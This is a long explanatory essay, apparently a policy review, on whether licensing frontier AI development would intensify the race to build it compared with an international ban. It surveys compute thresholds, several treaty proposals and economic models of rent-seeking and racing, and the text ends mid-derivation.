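# Does licensing the most capable AI intensify the race to build it?

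## The dispute and the proposals it concerns

Licensing advanced AI means that a public authority decides who may build the most capable systems, and on what terms. Several plans for an international agreement on AI would let approved developers keep building these systems under supervision, while everyone else would have to stay below a set level. Other plans would forbid anyone to build them. Supporters of both approaches want to avoid rushing into superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, but they disagree about how each approach would affect competition. Critics of licensing expect states and firms to race to enter the permitted top tier and then to enlarge it. Defenders of licensing think supervision would restrain states and firms, and that under a ban they would still compete by building up to the thresholds and exploiting loopholes.

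So far the dispute concerns proposals. As of October 2026, no international licensing scheme for AI exists, and talks between the United States and China have not produced one. Licensing was more popular in 2023, when OpenAI publicly called for licences for powerful models. Since then, the US federal government has grown worried about overregulation and has opposed state laws on frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The closest thing to a licence today is a US "voluntary framework" for frontier models, which the Trump administration reportedly finished in August 2026 but declined to publish. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats it as voluntary in name only.

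### Frontier AI, compute and thresholds

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield uses a narrower definition that is easier to put into law. It covers the models with the largest training compute yet, which may also pose risks to national security. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2×10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 about 2×10^25, ten thousand times as many.

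Counting operations is practical for regulators because a developer can state the planned compute before training begins, whereas people often learn what a model can do only afterwards. The operations also need specialised chips, which few companies make and which sit in large data centres that are hard to hide.

A compute threshold is a point on this scale at which the legal treatment changes, and lawmakers choose separately what that change is. The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk", and the Biden administration's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Neither threshold by itself amounts to a licence or a ban. Drafters of international agreements generally want lower thresholds. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposals at 10^21, 10^23, 10^24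 and 10^25 FLOP.

A fixed compute threshold also lets through more capable models over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP five years from now would match one of about 2.4×10^26 FLOP today (3^5 = 243). Some drafters therefore propose revising the threshold regularly, and under one proposal member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to do so. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms.

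### Licence, cap and prohibition

A licence permits a particular developer, on stated conditions, to do something that is forbidden without one. The authority that issues it can withdraw it if the developer breaks the conditions. A cap sets a quantity that nobody bound by it may exceed, such as 10^24 FLOP in a single training run. A prohibition forbids anyone to build AI above a stated level, for a fixed time or until a condition is met.

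Prohibitions, licensing schemes and common rules overlap in practice. A cap without exemptions prohibits everything above it. If one developer gets an exemption, the cap becomes a licensing scheme with a single licence. If the authorities keep raising the cap, developers can continue building stronger systems, but all at the same permitted pace. The cap is then a common rule, which is a limit on speed or capability that binds every competitor at once.

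A single proposal can also combine them. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, one of those reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues, would have a joint international laboratory develop models above 10^23 FLOP and would forbid everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5×10^25. That ceiling is slightly higher than the compute used to train GPT-4. Knowing that a plan "licenses" or "bans" frontier AI is therefore not very informative unless one also knows what it permits for the most capable models, to whom, and on what condition.

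### Five proposals

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. It would ban training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or giving an existing model more than 10^23 FLOP of further training. Developers training a model with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval, would be monitored and could use only techniques on an official list. Training below 10^22 FLOP would carry none of these duties. People could keep using existing models. The upper limit is low by current standards. Two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, already exceed it, at roughly 4×10^24 and 5×10^24 FLOP.

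The hardware rule would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a monitored facility. The largest cluster allowed outside such a facility, running continuously at full speed, would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. Someone cheating with unmonitored chips could therefore pass the lower threshold fairly easily but would take a long time to reach the upper one.

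The United States and China would govern this agreement through a council on which each holds a veto. They might lift the prohibition once alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had a record of success over several years. Another possible condition for lifting it is a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution. So even the strictest of the five plans could eventually allow something like a licensed top tier.

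In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which alone would be exempt from a global cap. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that performs at human level in all areas. In the version that Scholefield and colleagues summarise, the consortium would develop models above 10^24 FLOP, the same threshold at which MIRI's researchers would stop everyone.

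Scholefield and colleagues reject that exemption. Their proposed conditional AI safety treaty would let any developer, public or private, civilian or military, train models above a threshold if it passed audits of its models, information security and governance. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold. Developers would have to convince them that a model poses no unacceptable risk, and if an institute found such a risk, the state would have to ensure that development paused. The effect would be close to that of a licence with no limit on the number of holders, though the treaty does not use the word "licence".

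Belfield describes four institutions, drawing on the nuclear regime. National regulators would eventually approve frontier training runs in advance, as regulators now approve rocket launches. An International AI Agency, modelled on the body that inspects civil nuclear facilities, would check the national regimes. A chip agreement would bar states without a certified regime from importing advanced AI chips. A US-led partnership of allied governments and companies would carry out frontier training runs, absorb the remaining projects in stages and only then seek agreements with adversaries. National regulation alone would leave a handful of large firms leading AI development, while the partnership would replace them with one bloc.

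Plan A is a July 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. In the group's scenario, *AI 2040*, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios, in *First look* (2026), quotes the group as wanting "multiple companies across multiple countries scaling slowly and safely". Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text but speaks only for himself in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), explains the mechanism. Existing companies would train their models in licensed data centres open to auditors from the other side, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time and rate. Each country would regulate its own firms and verify what the others do, with no single world regulator. In the mid-2030s everyone would pause with AI at about the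 level of the best human experts. The main rival is Plan S, a years-long halt in capability gains, which the AI Futures Project concedes "might even be better than Plan A".

| Proposal | Status of the top tier | Who may build there | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement by Scher and colleagues, 2025 | Closed above 10^24 FLOP | Nobody; approved developers may train between 10^22 and 10^24 | Possible reopening after years of success in alignment research, with controls on misuse |
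| Multinational AGI Consortium, 2023, as Scholefield and colleagues summarise it | Open to one project above 10^24 FLOP | The consortium | A global cap on everyone else |
| Conditional AI safety treaty by Scholefield and colleagues, 2025 | Open above a threshold that safety institutes set | Any developer | Audits of models, security and governance; a pause if an institute finds unacceptable risk |
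| Four institutions by Belfield, 2024 | Open with prior approval of each run | Compliant firms at first, later a US-led allied partnership | A certified national regime, without which a state cannot import advanced chips |
| Plan A by the AI Futures Project, 2026 | Open up to a shared, rising ceiling | Companies in several countries | Licensed data centres, mutual audit, open research and a pause at top-expert level |

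The gain from being in the top tier varies widely among these proposals. Under the consortium, it would be influence over the only project of its kind. In Belfield's scheme, it would include access to chips, which he offers as the main incentive to take part. Plan A would set the same ceiling for every company, though companies would still compete for customers beneath it. The argument that licensing creates a prize may therefore hold for some of these plans but not others.

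### Three measures of racing

A developer is racing when it builds AI faster, or with less care, than it would if its rivals were not doing the same. Nobody can observe what a developer would have done without rivals, so the claim that licences intensify racing is hard to test as it stands. Splitting the claim into three questions makes it easier to handle.

The race could intensify in three ways. Competitors could move faster, which would show in the interval between frontier models, the growth of training compute, and spending on chips and data centres. More competitors could enter, which would show in the number of developers training near the threshold, applicants for licences, and states funding a national project. Competitors could also cut more corners, which would show in the weeks of testing before a release, the share of staff and computing power that goes to safety, and the number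 of audits that developers skip or rush.

A proposal can intensify the race by one measure and calm it by another. Plan A, for example, is partly meant to bring more developers to the frontier. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that other companies and countries should be able to catch up, since he fears a monopoly or oligopoly on AI. The plan's shared ceiling is meant to limit speed, and Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the basic aim as giving each country time to make its systems safe without worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead. If the plan worked, the race would look more intense judged by the number of developers at the frontier, but calmer judged by their speed or care. The consortium would replace several builders with one, which would make the race look calmer by the number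 of developers even if the remaining builder was in a hurry.

The definition of racing mentions only speed and care. Entry is also on the list because critics of licensing predict that a permitted tier will attract newcomers, and that prediction can turn out false. More entrants are evidence of more racing only if speed also rises or care also falls.

### Licensing compared with what

These measures need a baseline to be meaningful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without any rule five developers each train two frontier models a year and test each model for four weeks. Regulators then license three of the five to train one model a year each, with twelve weeks of testing. Output falls from ten frontier models a year to three, and testing time per model triples. But the two developers without licences keep their teams together for the next round, and four new firms start buying chips in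 the hope of qualifying. The number of organisations competing for the top tier rises from five to nine.

The licences have made the race slower and more careful than it would have been with no rule, though more crowded. They look worse than an effective prohibition, because there are three frontier models a year instead of none, and nine organisations are preparing to build something that nobody could build under a prohibition.

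A prohibition may not hold, however. Suppose it holds with probability p and otherwise fails at once, so that the old race of ten models a year resumes. The expected number of frontier models is then 10 × (1 − p) a year, which is lower than the three a year under licensing only if p is above 0.7. This assumes that the licences are certain to hold. If they have only an even chance of holding, the expected number of models under licensing rises to 6.5 a year (the average of three and ten), and the prohibition leads to fewer expected models at any p above 0.35.

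Someone who appears to be on Plan A's team estimates, in the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, that the deal has about a 50% chance of dissolving or degrading significantly by 2040. Scher and colleagues give no such estimate for their prohibition and do not promise that it would last. They expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a covert project builds superintelligence despite the agreement against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building it themselves.

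A failed agreement might also leave the world worse off than no agreement would have. Kokotajlo pointed out to Rodriguez and Cox that the world's stock of computing power keeps growing during a slowdown, so a race that resumed after a broken deal could use ten or even a hundred times as much. Plan A therefore has the parties destroy the data centres built since the deal if it collapses. Whether they would do so affects the calculation above. If the collapse of licensing led to twenty frontier models a year instead of ten, the expected number under licensing would be 11.5, and prohibition would do better whatever its chance of holding, as long as its own collapse still led to only ten.

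## The arguments on each side, step by step

How long an agreement lasts depends partly on what a competitor could gain by breaking it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of AI chips that could enforce agreements, compares possible agreements by how much a state would improve its chance of winning the race by defecting first. Critics of licensing think that letting licensed developers build the most capable AI keeps that gain large.

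The prize argument is roughly that licensing makes building frontier AI respectable, and that each licence is valuable because there are few of them. Outsiders therefore build up the capacity to qualify for one, while companies that already hold licences press for permission to build stronger AI. States without a licensed developer see the arrangement as discrimination and look for ways around it.

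The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, comes closest to making this whole argument. Supporters of a ban would find him awkward to cite, because he wants governments to regulate how people use AI and leave its development open. He states the claims about valuable licences and ambitious outsiders fairly directly. The claims about stigma, higher limits and discrimination are reconstructed from writers discussing related topics.

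### Permission and stigma

Under a prohibition, the staff, investors and customers of a company training a frontier model would know that the work was forbidden. A licence gives the same work official approval, so people who would have refused to take part have one less reason to refuse. Critics of licensing seem to rely on this claim without stating it.

The statements closest to this question are about what a ban could do. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) suggests that a clear proposal might give researchers "locked in races" something to coordinate around to get out of them. If governments ban frontier development, they can tell every company that nobody will be allowed to win the race, which they can't do if they license it.

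Research on international norms gives the claim some support. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) summarises a standard account in which advocates first promote a norm, many countries then adopt it quickly, and eventually people take it for granted. The paper also cites the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, who thinks countries have not used nuclear weapons since 1945 because of a norm against it, and that deterrence cannot explain their restraint. A norm against building superintelligence would still be at the first stage. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) reports that about 68,000 people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition. Advocates would find it harder to persuade countries to condemn something that licensed companies did openly.

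But a legal activity can still carry stigma. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) recommends that people refuse to invest in nuclear weapons work even though it is legal, as some already do with tobacco and gambling, and reports that many large banks, insurers and pension funds have adopted such policies. Tannenwald's taboo also concerns the use of nuclear weapons, and it developed while several states openly owned them. Frontier AI development is already legal and carries little stigma, so licensing could at most prevent a stigma from forming. Compared with having no rule, it might even create some stigma against unlicensed work.

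Fear may do more than shame to deter states from racing. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that leaders who understood superintelligence would have no incentive to rush to build it, because it would kill them too. The page concedes that a state might still try if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone.

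Whether building looks worthwhile depends heavily on the odds of death. Let V be the value a leader puts on winning and L the loss from everyone's death. With a 5% chance of death, building looks worthwhile if 0.95V is greater than 0.05L, so L has to be less than 19 times V. With a 95% chance, V has to be more than 19 times L. A regulator's approval could move leaders towards the lower estimate by suggesting that the top tier is survivable. The regulator may be right if the licensed tier stops well short of superintelligence, in which case winning would have real value.

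This calculation also assumes that nobody builds superintelligence if this leader holds back, but many competitors believe that someone else would. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has explained his participation by saying that it would happen without him. He would lose that reason if a ban held, but licensing his rivals would confirm it.

### Rents from scarce licences

In economics, a rent is income a firm earns beyond what it needs to stay in business, often because others cannot enter its market. If nine companies could build frontier AI and regulators license only three, each licence is valuable because it excludes competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) attributes most of competing developers' extra speed to the contest for a prize, at least in the baseline version of its model.

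Howard objects that licensing would make established companies harder to challenge, because newcomers would need permission to build a model as good as the best existing one. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) calls licensing impractical and anti-competitive, and prefers technical and behavioural standards enforced by a dedicated regulator. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that companies which call for regulation often help to write it, and can "convert public fears into private moats". It considers this risk especially high in AI because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

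These are arguments about monopoly, however, and a company whose rivals cannot enter has less reason to hurry. Scarce licences intensify racing only if companies can win or keep them by going faster, which depends on how the authority awards them. If it promises licences to whoever is at the frontier on a certain date, developers will race to be there. An auction would reward money more than speed. Awarding licences for a good safety record might make companies compete on safety, though they would also compete to look safe.

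A licence could also make a lead last longer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Being ahead is worth less when rivals catch up that quickly. If the licensing authority stops them from catching up, a lead of a few months could become a protected position for years, at least in the territory the licence covers.

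The prize therefore includes both the gain from being admitted to the top tier and the gain from being ahead within it. Issuing more licences reduces the first gain but does little to reduce the second unless there is also a limit on what licensees may build.

### Outsiders who build in order to qualify

Howard starts by distinguishing a model from a service based on it. Someone who holds the full model can modify it and use it for anything, while a customer of a restricted service can do only what the provider allows. If AI becomes extremely powerful, he argues, everyone who cares about money or power will want the full model. They could copy it through bribery or blackmail, train their own, or seek senior positions in the companies and government departments that control access.

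Only the outsiders who train their own models are new entrants to the race in the ordinary sense. Theft might still affect the race's speed by shortening everyone's lead, and outsiders who seek senior positions may only change who is in charge. Howard's outsiders also want access whether or not anyone gives them a licence. The prize argument further assumes that building capacity improves their chance of getting a licence.

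He put the price of training a frontier model at around $100 million in 2023, which most governments and many large companies could afford. Data centres can also be built quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre planned to take 12 months to build, the quickest of that size, and says the fastest frontier facility completed so far took about four months. A rich outsider with access to chips might therefore be able to prepare an application within about a year.

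A regulator could most easily break this step by controlling access to chips. If outsiders can buy chips first and apply later, they have a strong incentive to do so. Belfield's proposal would deny advanced chips to states without a certified regulatory regime, so approval would have to come first. Howard thinks restrictions on computing power cannot work, because gamers around the world could connect their machines over the internet and train models that way. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, is more optimistic that authorities could find large data centres, but less sure they could find smaller collections of chips. One H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them draws as much power as a town. He also estimates, speculatively, that about three factories make the essential component of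 nearly all AI chips.

States may also build capacity out of fear, even if they expect no rent. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe others will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would gain from racing even if the other held back. If this is right, licensed development need not provoke outsiders who can check what the licensees are doing. Outsiders who cannot check will see a rival getting stronger and have to guess where it will stop.

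### Pressure to raise the limits

A licensed company has data centres to pay for and experts whom the regulator needs to consult, and it can expect a higher limit to let it sell a better product. It therefore seems natural that licensees would press for higher limits, though this step too is a reconstruction.

Finke makes the closest argument, about a cap that binds everybody. He expects companies with a stake in frontier AI to put substantial effort into meeting whatever condition relaxes the cap, regardless of what the condition was for. If the condition were a certain score on a safety test, for example, they would have reason to train for the test. Licensees would have the same incentive, and they would also produce much of the evidence the regulator relies on.

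Groups can also push to restrict AI. Finke notes that some might spend money to keep limits in place even after safe development had become possible. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, warns of capture by industry and of lobbying by everyone else. For example, professional groups might seek a rule that a licensed human must review any AI output that competes with their work. The paper predicts that some of this lobbying would slow AI down.

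Licensees may also disagree among themselves. If they share a ceiling, a company that has reached it would want it raised, but a company still catching up would prefer that it stay where it is. A company already selling the best permitted model might not want to pay for the next one. This step in the argument is strongest when a few licensees are equally far along and would all profit from a higher limit. It is weaker when an independent party has to judge the evidence, or when two rival governments have to raise the ceiling together, as in Plan A.

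Even if licensees successfully lobby for a higher ceiling, they might not be racing. If they all want it so they can build new products, and the authority raises it for all of them at once, AI development speeds up without any licensee trying to beat a rival. That could be just as dangerous as a race, but ending the rivalry between licensees would not prevent it.

### Exclusion as discrimination

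A scheme that licensed a few developers in a few countries would allow some states to have the most powerful technology and forbid it to the rest. According to the prize argument, the excluded states will resent this, refuse to cooperate and perhaps start their own programmes. Scher describes a similar division in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the nuclear states keep their weapons and compensated the rest with access to nuclear power. An international monopoly on advanced AI research might not avoid the problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that such plans will face some of the obstacles that have long hindered international control of atomic energy.

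Applying the argument to AI licences is again a reconstruction. The nearest source, the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, concerns chips. It warns that China may be "forced permanently into second place" if the United States keeps its dominance in computing power and stops others from copying its models. It suggests that a deal would probably require parity. China would agree to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and the United States would give China equal access to the world's supply of chips.

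Exclusion can intensify the race only if the excluded states are able to compete in it. China obviously is. A small country without chips or a large AI industry may object just as strongly but have little effect on the frontier. Excluded states must also expect their exclusion to last. If any country that meets published standards can host a licensed developer, an excluded government can work on meeting those standards instead of evading the system.

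A ban only partly avoids the same complaint. It forbids the same training runs everywhere, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their ban would give up America's technological lead. But the United States and China would each hold a veto in the council that governed it, which other countries might also regard as discrimination.

Some people oppose a permitted top tier for reasons unrelated to racing, and they can do so while rejecting all five steps of the prize argument. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody, including regulators and international standards bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. On this view, exempting a trusted consortium from a global cap would be a mistake even if no other state or company wanted to compete with it, because the AI would be just as dangerous whoever built it.

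### A lawful and visible route

Defenders of licensing reply with the channelling argument, which holds that competitors will keep competing whatever the rule, so a government should give them a supervised way to do so. Abiri makes a similar argument when he writes that security comes from "channeling innovation through governance frameworks". He says companies report that well-designed rules make development smoother, and that investment flows towards regulated markets. He is writing about AI regulation in general, so applying his claims to licences requires further argument.

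The argument for licensing is that an ambitious company would rather develop AI legally, because legal developers can raise money, hire openly and sell what they make. To get a licence, the company tells the regulator where its chips are and what it plans to train. The regulator can then require security measures or longer testing, and can withdraw the licence if the company doesn't comply. Under a ban, the same company might have no lawful way to develop the AI it wants and no reason to tell the government anything.

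All this depends on the licence being worth more than what a company could gain by evading the rules. If the licence is very valuable, the regulator can make a strong threat to revoke it, but critics worry that companies will race harder to win it. If it is worth less, the threat of losing it might not deter anyone.

The regulator must also know what to demand. It can check whether a company has secured its models against theft or allowed twelve weeks for testing. But if Scher and colleagues are right about alignment, nobody can yet specify tests that would show that a superintelligence is safe. The channelling argument is therefore stronger for models that regulators understand than for those that most worry supporters of a ban.

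Licensing gives the regulator much more information about the companies that apply, but it makes forbidden training harder to detect. Because lawful frontier training continues, inspectors have to distinguish a permitted run from a forbidden one, possibly in the same data centre. Under a prohibition, any sufficiently large training run is a violation. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, the conditions under which they say verification has worked in the past. A licensed industry training ever larger commercial models would make that distinction harder to draw.

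It is also unclear whether defection would be more dangerous under licensing or under a ban. A licensee who broke the rules would start with an experienced team and a working data centre, but so would its rivals, who might catch up quickly. A state that broke a long-standing ban would have further to go, but other states would have just as far to go and would start later if they were slow to notice.

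### Working around a ban

According to the displacement argument, a ban moves competition into whatever the rule leaves open. The most obvious place is just below the legal limit, where companies would keep using better algorithms to make permitted models more capable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers a similar shift without a ban. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. If making it larger stopped improving models much, more companies could catch up with the leaders, chips would become easier to obtain, and a crowded field would compete for breakthroughs elsewhere. A legal cap might have the same effect, although a government could also restrict the search for breakthroughs.

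Developers could also use methods that the threshold does not count. According to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), a model trained below the threshold might match one trained above it by using much more computation when it answers questions. Many current techniques for doing this reach a plateau, however. The paper suggests that a rule might cover models pretrained with more than 10^26 FLOP, as well as those above a lower level, such as 10^24, if developers had trained them further to benefit from heavy computation when answering. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines several other techniques, including reusing or enlarging existing models, and proposes ways to cover them.

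Supporters of a ban reply that it has to cover more than training compute. Scher warns that if governments banned only large training runs or only AI research, progress would continue through the other. His proposed treaty restricts both, but he considers verifying the research ban one of the treaty's weak points. A few people with modest equipment can start work on a better algorithm, which is harder to detect than a large data centre that uses a lot of electricity.

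Competitors may also argue about what the banned activity is. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)* predicts that AI companies' lawyers will look for grey areas in any ban and advise on how to use them, as tax lawyers do for multinationals. Its rough guess is that companies that avoid tax legally achieve perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to prevent. A ban on AI that "could lead to human extinction" would be especially weak, because no court could establish a violation until it was too late. The paper recommends precise limits on dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to replicate autonomously, with liability that does not depend on intent. Nuclear safeguards use similarly precise thresholds, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.

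Precise limits can fail too. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how laws go wrong when they regulate a convenient substitute for what matters. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required royalties on equipment for copying music digitally, but its definition left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court found that the act did not apply because the device copied files from a hard drive, so anyone could avoid the law by passing music through a computer. The institute still sees value in simple rules. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is easier to enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some driving below 55 is dangerous. The institute recommends reviewing rules often and stating their purpose clearly.

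Developers could also move abroad. *From Slaves to Synths?* argues that prohibition alone seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive it underground or abroad. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) agrees that developers can generally avoid a local ban by moving, and concludes that the ban has to be international.

Much of this also applies to licensing. A company without a licence faces a ban, and it can work below the threshold, use methods the threshold misses or hire lawyers to find loopholes. Licensees can exploit gaps in their conditions. The displacement argument favours licensing over a ban only if the developers best able to get around a ban would accept licences and then have less reason to evade the rules. That seems plausible for a large company with a lot to lose, but less so for one that has just been refused a licence.

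Displaced work may also be much slower or less dangerous than the work it replaces. If a ban on large training runs slows developers to a tenth of their former rate of progress, it has still accomplished a lot. Scher and colleagues concede that bans are not usually the best response to dangerous technologies, but make an exception for superintelligence because the harm would be so great. So they would presumably accept a fair amount of displacement, as long as none of it led to superintelligence.

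### Bans that end and licences open to all

The best reply to the prize argument is that a temporary ban also leaves a prize. Finke considers an agreement that expires on a fixed date unless its members renew it. If developers were confident that it would lapse, they could spend the years before then preparing for a burst of development. Everyone with an interest in the outcome could also concentrate their lobbying as the date approached. Governments could forbid the preparations, but Finke notes that this would make the agreement harder to enforce.

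Delay and uncertainty do make the prize smaller. Suppose a place in the top tier would be worth 100 today, and an investor wants 10% more for each year of waiting. If a ban is certain to end after two years, the place is worth about 83 (100 ÷ 1.1²). If the ban has an even chance of ending after ten years and otherwise becomes permanent, the place is worth about 19 (half of 100 ÷ 1.1¹⁰). The first ban would hardly discourage anyone from preparing, but the second might. However, a government that expected the winner to dominate the world would probably not reason like this investor.

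The best reply to critics of the channelling argument is to stop limiting the number of licences. If every developer who qualifies can get a licence, holders earn no scarcity rent, because they cannot profit from the exclusion of qualified rivals. The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues comes close to this, since it would admit any developer that passed its audits. Excluded states would also have less reason to complain of discrimination, as long as their developers had a realistic chance of passing.

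Even under an open licence, if the audits are expensive enough, only large companies will apply, and they will enjoy some of the same protection. An open licence also makes building capacity a safer investment. An outsider competing for one of three licences may spend billions and not get one, while an outsider who only has to meet a published standard can be fairly sure of admission. More companies might then join the top tier, even though each place in it would be worth less.

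Open entry also doesn't reduce what a developer gains by being ahead. Reducing that gain requires a common rule, such as the shared ceiling in Plan A, which would stop any licensee from pulling far ahead while still letting newcomers catch up. The one large gain left for licensees to pursue together would be a higher ceiling, and the governments that set the ceiling would have to refuse to raise it for years.

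## What economic models of racing imply for licences

Economists have long studied how much people spend to get privileges from governments. In 1967 Gordon Tullock pointed out that a monopoly harms society beyond its high prices, because companies also use up money and talent trying to become or remain the monopolist. *Rent Seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017) surveys the research that followed and describes governments as the main source of such privileges. A scarce licence to build frontier AI would be a clear example.

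### A contest for one licence

Tullock later proposed a simple model of these contests. Suppose n companies compete for a single government licence worth R to the winner. Company i spends x_i trying to win it and can't recover the money if it loses. Its chance of winning is x_i/X, where X is the total spent by all the companies, so its expected profit is R × x_i/X − x_i.

An extra dollar raises the company's chance of winning by (X − x_i)/X². The company keeps spending until R(X − x_i)/X² = 1, where one more dollar adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings. If the companies are all alike, each spends the same amount x, so X = nx and the condition becomes (n − 1)R/(n²x) = 1. Each company therefore spends (n − 1)R/n², and together they spend (n − 1)R/n.

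If the licence is worth $10 billion, two companies competing for it spend $2.5 billion each, or $5 billion in total. Five companies spend $1.6 billion each, or $8 billion in total. As more companies compete, each spends less, but their total spending gets closer to the full value of the licence.

The model also suggests how many companies would enter. Before the cost of preparing an application, each company's expected profit is R/n², which is $2.5 billion with two companies and $400 million with five. If an application costs $400 million to prepare, five companies break even on average and a sixth company would lose money. Preparing the five applications costs $2 billion, which brings total spending to $10 billion, equal to the value of the licence.

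Contestants seem to spend less in practice. According to Hillman and Long, Tullock himself noticed less of this spending than the size of the rents would suggest. His explanations included that democratic governments can't hand out favours too openly, and that lobbying is often done by groups whose members all share the benefit. The second explanation wouldn't apply much to a licence that goes to one named company. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests*, by Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, shows that contestants don't overspend on average, but that when the highest spender always wins, total spending exceeds the prize in 44 to 50% of cases.

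This spending need not speed up AI progress. Tullock was mostly thinking of lobbying, and a company can't spend the money it gives to lobbyists on chips. The contest becomes a race only if the authority rewards speed. It might do so unintentionally, because it would probably want evidence that an applicant can build frontier AI.

Now suppose any company can have a licence if it meets a published standard, and meeting the standard costs q. Companies no longer compete for licences, because spending more than q gains a company nothing and one company's spending doesn't reduce another's chance of getting a licence. Total spending may still be high. If the standard costs $2 billion and five companies meet it, they spend $10 billion, which is more than the $8 billion they would have spent competing for one licence. But the authority can choose what they spend it on, and it might welcome $10 billion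 of spending on security and testing.

The standard for a licence must not depend on what rivals do. If companies qualify by having one of the three best models, they again have to outdo each other. A lottery among qualified companies would avoid this while keeping the number of licences small, provided that companies can't buy extra tickets.

### A race with a shared danger

Contestants in Tullock's model can lose only their money. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the Texas A&M economist Li Gan, adds the possibility of a catastrophe. Gan's model covers what he calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

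Each AI company, or lab, chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and customers get the rest. The lab's total computing power doubles every six months whatever it chooses, so a lab that slows down has more chips by the time it reaches each level of capability. As a result, halving the research share from 50% to 25% lengthens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 22.

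The labs compete for a commercial prize, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win it. If lab n arrives after T_n months, its chance of winning is e^(−κT_n) divided by the sum of that expression over all the labs. Economists call this a logit contest. The parameter κ (kappa) measures how much the market rewards speed, because each month of lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by e^κ. Gan uses a κ of 0.075, so a lab one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level. If κ were zero, every lab would have the same chance whenever it arrived, so none would have a reason to hurry.

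The labs also share a hazard, because a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them hoped to gain. Some of the danger comes from existing powerful models, and some from training new ones whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers. If labs go slower, they know more about safety when they reach each level of capability, but they also spend longer at that level. In Gan's baseline, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay makes a catastrophe less likely.

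He then asks how much safer a month of delay has to make the world before a lab will accept it. He calls this amount the lab's hurdle:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less a lab values a payoff that comes a month later. π is the share of the industry's final value that the labs are competing over. If the winner gets a prize Π and every surviving lab also gets B whether it wins or not, then π = Π/(Π + NB).

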